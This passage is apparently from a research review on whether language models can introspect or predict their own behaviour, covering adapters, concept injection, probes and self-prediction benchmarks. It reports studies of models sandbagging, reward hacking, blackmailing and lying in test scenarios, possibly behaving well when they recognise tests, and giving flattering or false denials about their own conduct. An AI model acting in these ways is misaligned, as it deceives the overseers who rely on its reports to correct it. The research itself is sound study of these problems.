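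False confessions are a bigger problem. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models that lacked the behaviours it had learned to report, the models tended to claim those behaviours anyway. One test involved sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Two models that did sandbag reported something like it in 33% of their responses, while models with other hidden behaviours did so in 15.8% of theirs. At those rates, if one model in ten sandbagged, only about 19% of such confessions would come from models that actually do it.

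With the adapter, the model also described newly added behaviours more often than ones it had always had. When the researchers added a hidden behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of responses. When the behaviour was present in the original model throughout the adapter's training, the model described it in 8% to 10% of responses, compared with zero without an adapter.

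Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, they confined an adapter to a single layer and made it about as simple as an adapter can be. It still did 69% as well as the full version, though an adapter that small has little room to learn how to decode a model's habits from scratch. Larger models benefited more. Accuracy on behaviours similar to those the adapter was trained on rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion, but stayed below 10% at every size without an adapter. The researchers don't claim that this is introspection as Binder and colleagues defined it, and leave that question to later work.

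Somebody had deliberately trained most of these behaviours into the models, but real fine-tuning also has side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, all fine-tuned by other people for their own purposes. To measure the side effects, they gave each model and its original version 1,523 prompts, many of them harmful requests, such as asking for a phishing email, and scored how far the models complied. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories.

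The adapters worked to some extent on models and categories left out of their training. The best results generally came from a design that takes the original network's output and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. Yoshida and colleagues suggest using such reports as a first check that takes few resources, before full safety tests.

Both kinds of adapter require a model that is already fine-tuned. A company could fine-tune a test copy on its business conversations, attach an adapter and ask the copy what had changed before deploying it.

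### Noticing an injected concept

The reports so far are about how models behave. Lindsey investigated whether a model can also notice something happening inside itself. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. To find a pattern that represents bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words.

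Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and sometimes did, and asked in every trial whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. In some trials, Lindsey added the pattern for a word to the model's activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

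Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most effective strength, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released versions of Claude claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made Claude more likely to say yes, and found no such effect, at least on unrelated questions to which it normally answered no.

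Claude often missed weak injections, while strong ones could overwhelm it, so that it began to describe specks of dust as if it could see them. In one trial the injected word was "ocean", and Claude denied noticing anything but then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether anything unusual was happening without first explaining the experiment, Claude seemed to notice the injection in only 2 of 50 trials. Claude also described how the injected thoughts felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made those details up.

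A second experiment tested whether models can tell what they meant to say. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked Claude whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the word didn't have this effect. Claude therefore seems to judge what it intended by checking its earlier activations. Interfering with those activations can also give a model a false belief about its own intentions.

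Lindsey would keep the word "introspection" for reports like these, about a model's present internal state. Lindsey calls predicting one's response to a given prompt "self-modelling". Lindsey accepts that models can predict themselves better than they can predict other models, and attributes this to their access to concepts they have learned. But a model could do this without being aware of its own processing. In earlier work, Lindsey and other researchers found that the mechanism a model uses to judge whether it knows about something appears to be separate from the one that retrieves the facts. A model can therefore correctly report whether it knows something without retrieving what it knows.

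Judging a modification mainly requires self-modelling, the ability to predict one's own behaviour. A model that detected every injected thought might still be unable to predict how training on a thousand flattering conversations would change its behaviour.

A model's denial that anything inside it has changed is weak evidence that nothing has, because models may be able to detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model normally denied that anything had happened, even though its activations contained clear signs of the injection, which faded in the last few layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective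 Awareness* (2026) reports a similar effect in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Suppressing the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

### How ordinary training could produce self-knowledge

Developers don't normally train models to detect injected concepts, so the ability must be a by-product of something else. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces when it appears, using OLMo, a model whose makers have published copies from each stage of its training. The earliest version often claimed to detect an injection whether or not there had been one. Fine-tuning on example answers didn't help. The model began to tell the two cases apart only after its makers trained it to prefer the better of two answers.

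In further experiments, training on pairs of answers about any one subject produced some ability, and leaving out any one subject didn't remove it. The ability almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels that marked the better answers. The model apparently became sensitive to disturbances in its own activations as a side effect of learning to tell better answers from worse ones, and doesn't seem to have picked up the ability from text about AI.

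In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for similar origins for self-prediction. They first tested 11 models without any special training. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word in an answer it hadn't yet written. In another, it read one of its own answers and had to identify which of several similar questions had prompted it. On average, the models predicted themselves better than they predicted each other, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This comparison is less demanding than Binder and colleagues' because the outside models were given no examples of the behaviour they were predicting.

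The same study gives some reason to think that models can predict the outcome of long answers. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 difficult ethical dilemmas with two options and let it reason at length before choosing. Separately, they asked it for an immediate choice, and for an immediate prediction of what it would choose after careful thought. The predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning much better than the immediate choices did. This is an advance on earlier models, which failed to predict their film reviews, although a choice between two options is easier to predict than a whole text.

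This may not show much self-knowledge, however, because asking a model about careful thought could just make it more careful. Consistent with this, Naphade and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention over more of the dilemma when predicting its later choice than when answering directly. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis, closer to what written reasoning would produce. The model may have been making a better decision while predicting, with no special insight into its later one.

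To see how self-prediction could arise, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 questions. They taught it to use randomly assigned words from a list of 50 as the first or second word of its answers. Afterwards, they gave it the same questions and asked it to predict the first or second word of its answer, choosing only from the list. The model had become better at predicting the words it had learned to use, even though the training had never asked it about itself.

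This may be part of why models can describe a taste for risk that nobody described to them. This doesn't require inside information, since another model could learn the same 500 pairings by studying them. It also suggests why a model might know its habits after training without being able to foresee them. The fine-tuning that taught Qwen3-8B to use the assigned words also taught it to predict them, so it gained that knowledge only as its behaviour changed.

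## The case that models describe AI systems in general, not themselves

In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them. That could happen without introspection. If a model uses its own tendencies to guess what any system will do, its guesses will fit its own behaviour best and a very similar model's almost as well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore argues that a test of introspection has to compare a model with others nearly identical to it.

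### Comparing a model with its near-twins

They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. Researchers can read off the probability that an open model gives to any sentence, so they can measure what it prefers without asking it. For a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the measured preference is

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and recorded how strongly it favoured one answer. They checked how well each model's stated preferences matched the measured preferences of all 21 models, including its own. Some of these were versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. A model that can introspect should describe its own preferences better than those of another version this similar to it.

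The models showed no sign of special knowledge of themselves. They usually picked the grammatical sentence, whether their preferences were stated or measured, but the correlation between a model's stated and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25. A model's statements matched the measured preferences of similar models slightly better than those of dissimilar ones. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, the statements matched the model's own preferences no better than those of other models. The result was the same when models had to choose the next word of a text, even if the text was a string of random words, which has no right answer for all the models to agree on.

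Song and colleagues grant that larger, closed models might do better. They also did not train their models to predict their own behaviour, and Binder and colleagues found little ability to do so before such training. Song and colleagues' result is strongest as a criticism of method, because it shows how comparing dissimilar models can mislead.

The example of the sleeper and the thermometer comes from a second paper by the same three researchers and Harvey Lederman. In it, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models about their "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever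 the real setting. A model judged the temperature behind its own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and none did better than guessing.

A model's temperature is hard for it to detect because temperature takes effect only after the network has calculated the probability of each word. The model can learn about it only from the words that come out. Failing to detect it is therefore weak evidence about whether a model knows the tendencies contained in its weights.

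### Predicting rates of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar made a similar comparison for behaviour that developers care about. Their nine evaluations measured:

- demographic bias in decisions about matters such as loans and parole
- accuracy on exam questions
- sycophancy, or giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees
- reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
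- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, in extreme scenarios
- making booking changes that an airline's policy forbids
- handing the airline's customers over to a human.

The study tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each leading model ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries in all.

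Each evaluation has several conditions, which for sycophancy are exam subjects. A model might give in to 40% of users who dispute a correct answer about law but only 10% who dispute one about physics, and a good predictor should predict a higher rate for law. The researchers scored each of fifteen prediction methods by the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

The methods differed in how much the predictor could see and whom the question was about. Averaged over all models and evaluations, the main results were:

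| What the predictor sees | Model asked about itself | Model asked about "capable AI agents in general" | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10, from other models' reports about themselves |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28, from Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35, from other models' answers about themselves |
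| Other models' measured behaviour | – | – | +0.53 |

Models given only a description of the situation could predict almost nothing about where they would behave worse. Seeing the exact questions improved their predictions, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which requires no prediction from the model itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because that average uses real test results the model hasn't seen, but its accuracy shows how much of their behaviour the models share.

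Models did better when they compared two situations and said which was more likely to produce the behaviour (+0.22). Blandfort and Pawar also had another model write new scenarios resembling the test, then measured how the tested model behaved in them. This was the most expensive method and scored only +0.14 overall, although it was the best predictor of blackmail and the other extreme behaviours (+0.56). When the scenario writer could see the real test material, the score for those behaviours fell to +0.27. The new scenarios then looked like an email inbox but rarely included the pressure that led models to misbehave. A company that tests a modified model on invented conversations could be misled in the same way.

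### How much there was to know

A low score may mean only that the measurements were noisy. The exam-based tests of accuracy and sycophancy used 20 questions per subject. A model that gives in 20% of the time in the long run might give in on 2 of these 20 questions, or on 6, and a correct prediction of 20% would then seem wrong. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that even a perfect predictor could expect given this noise.

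To estimate the ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar simulated pairs of repeat measurements with the same rates and numbers of samples as the real ones. The correlation between the two simulated sets gives the reliability of the measurements, and the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a predictor that scores 0.4 reaches half of the ceiling. They left out cases with a reliability below 0.5. In the typical remaining case, models that saw the exact questions reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise doesn't explain their poor results.

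Another possibility is that all models behave alike, which would leave a model nothing special to know about itself. The share of behaviour that is specific to one model is at most about

1 − (r/c)²

where *r* is the correlation between that model's rates and the average of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.72 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The other models' behaviour then accounts for 81% of the variation that can be measured reliably.

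This share was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 10% for reward hacking. People who argue that models have self-knowledge can fairly exclude those two evaluations. The share was far higher for demographic bias and the two airline evaluations, reaching about 97% for forbidden booking changes.

The results for these behaviours are more mixed than the averages suggest. On demographic bias, models that saw the exact questions scored +0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general. On the two airline behaviours, they scored higher when asked about themselves: +0.11 against −0.09 for forbidden booking changes, and +0.22 against +0.02 for handing customers to a human. A gap like this would be expected if models were describing themselves, especially on behaviours where there is most to know. But other models' answers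 about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21), and each airline score is based on only seven conditions.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers about itself with the behaviour of every model. If a model has privileged access, its answers should fit its own behaviour much better than other models' behaviour. The answers correlated +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

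The models gained no special benefit from their own records either. After reading the measured history of every model in the group, each of the six smaller models predicted the rest of its own behaviour no better than it predicted the rest of another model's. In a test where the models predicted one another's exam accuracy, with each model identified by name, the other five all predicted Llama 3.3's accuracy better than Llama 3.3 did.

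After the researchers removed everything that the other models' behaviour could explain, predictions based on the exact questions still had a small correlation (+0.12) with the model's own behaviour. Most of this came from demographic bias and sycophancy. The remaining correlation might reflect self-knowledge, but a model could also achieve it by reading the questions carefully and noticing something that applies to AI systems in general.

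Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned how AI assistants behave from text about them, and that ordinary training never rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A model's answer about itself would then be a prediction about a typical assistant, phrased in the first person. Such a prediction can still be useful, but it will be least useful when the model differs from the typical assistant, as it may after being modified.

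The researchers wrote down thirteen predictions before they scored the final test data. Nine held, one partly held and three failed. One failed prediction concerned the small advantage that models had shown in predicting themselves. In earlier data this advantage was largest for exam accuracy and forbidden tools, but in the final data it almost disappeared for exam accuracy and reversed for forbidden tools.

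### A flattering answer

Models consistently predicted more favourable results when the question asked about "you" than when it asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rate they predicted for themselves was 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Every model said it would never use the forbidden tools, including models that often used them.

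The two wordings seem to produce different kinds of answer. A model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and predict zero when asked what it would do, but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. Models also denied misconduct more strongly when the question described it more explicitly. One Gemini model predicted that it would reward hack 75% of the time, but its average prediction fell to zero when the question stated that this meant choosing the wrong answer for points.

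Blandfort and Pawar can't fully tell whether models are ignorant of their own behaviour or deliberately misreporting it. They tried several ways of making an admission easier. In one, a model reported only how many items on a list applied to it, so that no single answer was incriminating, but this revealed nothing. When they used slang and a reassurance that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave informative answers about forbidden tools, but other models did not.

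In the current-value test, a model with this bias would overrate the option of staying as it is, so it might turn down a correction it needs. If it overrated its successor equally, the two errors would cancel, but the experiment didn't cover successors.

### Larger models

Larger models are not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations where the two groups could be compared, the leading models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves somewhat better, but a trend that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

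When the leading models saw the exact questions, reasoning helped two of the three predict their own behaviour, but it also helped them answer the same question about AI agents in general. Reasoning seems to have made them better at predicting how an assistant would respond, not how they differ from other assistants.

### Training a model on its own record

If ordinary training doesn't teach models about themselves, developers could try to teach them deliberately. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on the models' own measured behaviour. They studied how much more readily a model endorses something when that means answering "yes" rather than "no", a habit that varies a great deal between models. Each model saw groups of example questions along with the percentage of similar questions to which it had answered yes. The researchers then tested it on 40 categories of question left out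 of the training.

| Model | Predictions before training, against behaviour then | Predictions after training, against new behaviour | Predictions after training, against old behaviour | Change in the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

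All four models became better at predicting this habit, but the training also changed the habit. Afterwards, Qwen described its old behaviour better than its new one. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed the most, also partly described its old behaviour, although its predictions fitted its new behaviour better.

The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model gives in to 30% of users and is trained to report that rate. If this training makes it give in to only 20%, the reported rate is wrong. Its developers can measure it again and train it to report 20%, but that may change its behaviour again. The process settles only if these changes shrink until the model describes itself correctly and further training on that description changes nothing. Gemma came close after one round. They didn't test whether the other models would reach that point.

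People can usually learn a fact about their habits without changing them much, but a neural network uses the same weights to behave and to describe its behaviour, so training it to describe itself differently may also change how it behaves. A system that modifies itself would therefore also have to predict the effects of any fine-tuning meant to improve its self-knowledge. As Blandfort and Pawar suggest, the system could instead keep a record of its behaviour outside its weights, which it could read without changing them. But each later modification would make the record out of date until someone measured the system again.

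The gains were also narrow, with no consistent improvement on sycophancy or exam accuracy. On demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. Part of this rise came from Gemma becoming easier to predict, because the training had made it more like the other models. The average of those models also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12.

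Blandfort and Pawar then repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, in which a model predicts a property of its answer to one prompt. Llama's accuracy at this task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general descriptions of itself and its behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other model families showed much the same pattern. That a model can predict its answers to single prompts therefore doesn't show that it can describe its general behaviour, such as how often it will flatter people.

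The researchers' tentative explanation is that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it will give, so training only has to connect that information to its words. But a rate across thousands of situations may not be present in the activations for any one prompt. In that case, training might only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number.

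### Noticing that something is unusual

Other critics have re-examined the experiments in which models seem to report their internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must involve privileged access, and it must come from what the paper calls second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside the network rose above a threshold could be very accurate without meeting the second condition.

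Singh and colleagues first looked at experiments that seem to meet the condition of privileged access. In one by Ji-An and colleagues, the model is given sentences with labels that researchers calculated from its own activations, and must then label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words alone, before the network had processed them. For labels based on the main patterns in the activations, the classifiers did at least as well as the model. In a version where the labels tracked whether a sentence described something unethical, they scrambled the link between the labels and ethics, and the model's accuracy fell to about that of always giving the most common label.

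In another experiment, models had to report how strongly they believed a fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, when the prompt suggested Rome. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" put the strength of Llama's belief into the right one of three categories 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama itself.

The injected-thought experiments do require privileged access, because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues argue that a model could still succeed by noticing that something is odd. To test this, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had detected real injections, as Claude did, but they also often reported an injected thought in the gaslight condition. When the models could choose between an altered prompt,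 altered activations and no alteration, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no alteration".

Singh and colleagues couldn't run Lindsey's version of the experiment, so their results don't show that Claude would fail it. They don't deny that models can introspect, and they say training could probably teach models to distinguish the two cases. They accept that self-prediction in Binder and colleagues' experiment may involve privileged access, but they don't count it as strong introspection because the model may only be simulating its answer.

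The confusion between prompts and activations is a more practical problem for judging modifications. A model that can detect only that something is unusual can't distinguish a change to its network from strange instructions.

### Information that the model doesn't report

Besides asking a model about itself, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a probe to separate the information present inside a model from what appears in its answers. They gave versions of OLMo nine numbered sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them and asked which sentence it was. They also used a probe to try to identify the sentence from the activations just before the model's reply.

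Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the largest model scored 11.1%, the same as guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model reached 89.6% and the probe 99.1%. The information was therefore present in the model long before the model could report it. The probe also found the disturbed sentence more often than chance in untrained networks with random weights.

Rubin and colleagues conclude that locating a disturbance may be easier than it looks, because the network's architecture carries a clear trace of it forward. A model that learns to report this trace need not have wider access to its own workings. Its success also depends on where the disturbance occurs, as the finished model's accuracy dropped to 37.7% when the researchers introduced the disturbance a few layers later.

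*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a similar gap in a smaller Qwen model. The model gave the same answer every time it was asked whether anything inside it had changed, so the answer gave an overseer no information (an AUROC of exactly 0.5). But the model was less confident in that answer after a real change, and using its confidence alone to detect changes gave an AUROC of 0.647.

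Probes can also predict what a model is about to do. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Each probe had to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning in writing, and made a prediction only when it was confident enough to be right about 90% of the time. Under that rule, it predicted whether the model would comply or refuse for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests. On a set of questions that might have no answer, it predicted whether the model would try to answer for only 15%. A later version of the paper reports that a warning system built on such probes cut successful attempts to get round a model's safety training by 91%.

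Despite the paper's title, these predictions come from probes, not from the model itself. The probes did worse on long answers and couldn't predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct, since that depends on facts the model may not have learned.

Models that reason at length often don't settle on an answer until they are partway through. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, ran the same prompts repeatedly on four such models. Depending on the model and the type of behaviour, between 23% and 88% of the prompts led to different behaviour on different runs. In one example, a model complied with a doubtful request 70% of the time when it began with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began with "Alright". Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could then predict only how likely it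 was to comply.

Kortukov and colleagues trained probes to estimate that probability after each sentence of reasoning, and the probes picked the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. They also found that a pattern showing that a model has just flattered someone is a poor predictor of whether it is about to do so. Probes that look for bad behaviour in finished text may therefore give little warning. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) instead uses the activations from the prompt to forecast the model's activations while it answers. The forecasts retain enough information to help predict behaviour such as deception.

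All this suggests that a model contains more information about its behaviour than it states. But the information mostly concerns the answer in progress. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) points out that probes usually predict a property of the current run rather than the model's behaviour over many runs. Nobody has yet shown that a probe can extract the overall rates that Blandfort and Pawar asked about, and they name testing this as the natural next experiment. Like the introspection adapters, a probe can reveal the effects of fine-tuning only after training.

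### What the tests leave out

Defenders of self-knowledge can reply that Blandfort and Pawar asked a different question from the studies that found it. Naphade and colleagues conclude that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, and that this access arises from ordinary training. Their tasks concerned particular answers, such as which word a model would use. The difference in questions may explain part of the disagreement, since a model could know what it would say next without knowing how often it misbehaves.

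Blandfort and Pawar's tests are also least informative about the leading models. Several of these never misbehaved in the more realistic scenarios, so there were no high and low rates of misbehaviour to tell apart. These models may be well behaved, or they may have recognised the tests and behaved well because of that. The researchers used only low levels of reasoning. For long tasks, they showed models only the opening situation, so a poor prediction might reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long exchange. Asking for a single number may also miss conditional knowledge, such as "I would give in if the user seemed upset".

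The best reply to Blandfort and Pawar's explanation comes from work on training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) used the method of Plunkett's earlier experiment, in which models learned randomly chosen preferences only from examples of choices. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to make choices, such as between washing machines, on behalf of 100 fictional characters.

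After 1,000 steps of training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences. But when the researchers asked it to state the preferences, its answers had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the ones it was acting on. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen slightly, to 0.92, and the second had jumped to 0.83, although no one had trained the model to describe the preferences.

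The researchers then looked inside the network and found that, during training, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier, perhaps to where the parts of the network that put things into words could use it. They also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. In the accurate models, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for describing. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, where 1 is a perfect match. This is evidence that the accurate descriptions came partly from the same source as the choices.

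A preference is a tendency across many situations, so this result counts against the idea that training can only attach a number to a type of question. It is still far from the knowledge that a self-modifying system needs. The model was describing fictional characters whose preferences follow a simple formula. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose well but never learned to describe their choices accurately, and two of them tended to describe the opposite of what they did.

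Even the largest model could hardly describe its new behaviour after 1,000 steps, although it had already acquired it. It would have given a poor answer if training had stopped then and it had been asked what had changed, but a good one after another 2,000 steps.

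## Can a model tell whether a prompt change will alter its answer?

A prompt edit is the smallest modification to a language model. Developers can check its effect so easily, by running both prompts, that they rarely need a prediction. Prompt edits are still a good first test of self-prediction, because if a model can't predict the effect of one added sentence, there is little reason to trust its prediction of how training on a thousand examples would change it.

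In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict things such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it. The models generally did poorly. Zeng and colleagues then built a benchmark that centres on prompt edits.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

The researchers took questions from four existing collections, which cover school arithmetic, short programming tasks, requests that may be harmful, and tests for social bias. They applied one of 17 edits to each question. One edit adds "Hint: The correct answer is 42", another asks for code with at least one print statement, and another replaces a safety warning with a plea from someone whose family has supposedly been kidnapped. The researchers ran the model on the original and edited prompts and recorded whether its answer changed. For code, they checked a feature such as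 whether the program contained a loop, because two programs rarely match word for word.

Some questions ask how likely an edit is to change the answer. To measure this, the researchers run each prompt K times and compare every answer to the original with every answer to the edited version:

flip rate = (number of pairs that differ) / K²

If all five runs of the original prompt give 623 and four of the five runs of the edited prompt give 622, then 20 of the 25 pairs differ and the flip rate is 0.8.

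For their main comparison of 18 models, however, the researchers ran each prompt only once to limit the cost. They turned off random word choice where they could, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models don't allow this. A single run can then suggest a change that the edit didn't cause. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with or without the edit. Its answers to the original and edited prompts will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and no amount of self-knowledge would let it predict when. The researchers found that extra runs made little difference to the overall score of Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama can run without randomness, so the same may not be true of the reasoning models.

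### Scores on nine types of question

In a separate conversation, the model answers questions about its own behaviour. A yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model predicts a rate *r* and the measured rate is *g*, it scores

1 − (r − g)²

Skill is again the margin over a baseline, which here always gives the most common answer or the average measured rate. When the model has to write text, the baseline is simply zero. These are the skill scores of three open models:

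| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Which of three parts of the prompt affects it most? | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
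| How confident did you say you were in your answer? | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| How likely is a certain feature to appear in your answer? | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| What will your full answer be? | +0.17 | +0.49 | +0.34 |
| Write an edit that would change your answer | +0.49 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Average | −0.01 | +0.11 | +0.08 |

Qwen and GPT-OSS have positive averages only because of the two writing tasks, where any success counts as skill. The other seven rows average −0.10 for Llama, −0.01 for Qwen and −0.03 for GPT-OSS. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because the baseline uses the actual overall rate at which a model's answers change, which the model hasn't seen. A model could rank edits well by how likely they are to change its answer and still score below zero because it underestimates how often its answers change.

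Of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average score, at +0.147, where +1 would mean perfect prediction. Stronger models did not consistently score higher. Qwen3-8B's average was about twice that of Llama 3.3 70B (+0.056), which has almost nine times as many weights. On the yes-or-no question about edits, some small and mid-sized models beat several leading ones. Reasoning before answering helped some model families and hurt others.

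Six leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the yes-or-no question correctly about 76% of the time on average, and picked the right one of three edits 92% of the time. Neither score has a baseline subtracted. The 92% figure overstates the models' ability because ties count as correct, so any choice is right if none of the three edits changes the answer.

### Predicting the sensible answer

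In one arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the task is to find their combined weight. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The edit adds a note in brackets: "In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb." With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. But when Zeng and colleagues asked the two models whether the note would change their answer, both replied that it would not, because they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem.

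Claude Opus 4.7 also answered no, correctly, since it gave 622 in only three runs. But its reason was almost the same as the other two models' reason. All three identified the note as wrong and predicted that they would ignore it, which happened to be true of Claude. Claude's correct answer is therefore very weak evidence that it could predict its own behaviour.

The models were shown the edited problem and could have predicted their answers correctly by solving it as if it were a real question. They seem instead to have worked out the correct answer and assumed they would give it. When GPT-5.5 had to solve the edited problem, it noticed the same conflict but took the note as an instruction to use the recorded weight. The mistaken predictions resemble a tendency that Blandfort and Pawar found, in which a model asked about its own conduct states a policy instead of estimating what it would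 do.

In another example, which involved no edit, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a function that finds how deeply the parentheses in a piece of text are nested. When asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of built-in functions, such as "max" or "len", Claude gave a probability of 0.92, because "max" is the usual way to keep track of the deepest level. In five runs, its code used "max" once and a plain comparison four times, so its score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.48. Five runs are few, but if the true rate were 92%, a result this low would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of five runs. Claude had described how programmers usually write such code rather than how it usually wrote it.

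Claude also overestimated the effect of an explicit instruction. A problem about a jigsaw puzzle asked for the answer in hours and ended with a request to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude said this request affected its answer most, although it had ignored it in all five runs. The request for hours did affect the answer, because without it Claude usually answered in minutes. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common such mistakes are.

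### Finding an edit that would work

A model that can identify what determines its answers should also be able to predict what would change them. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. If a doctor asks what would change this prediction, the model might answer that it would have predicted a low risk at a pressure of 110. Researchers call this answer a counterfactual explanation and can test it by giving the model the same case with a pressure of 110.

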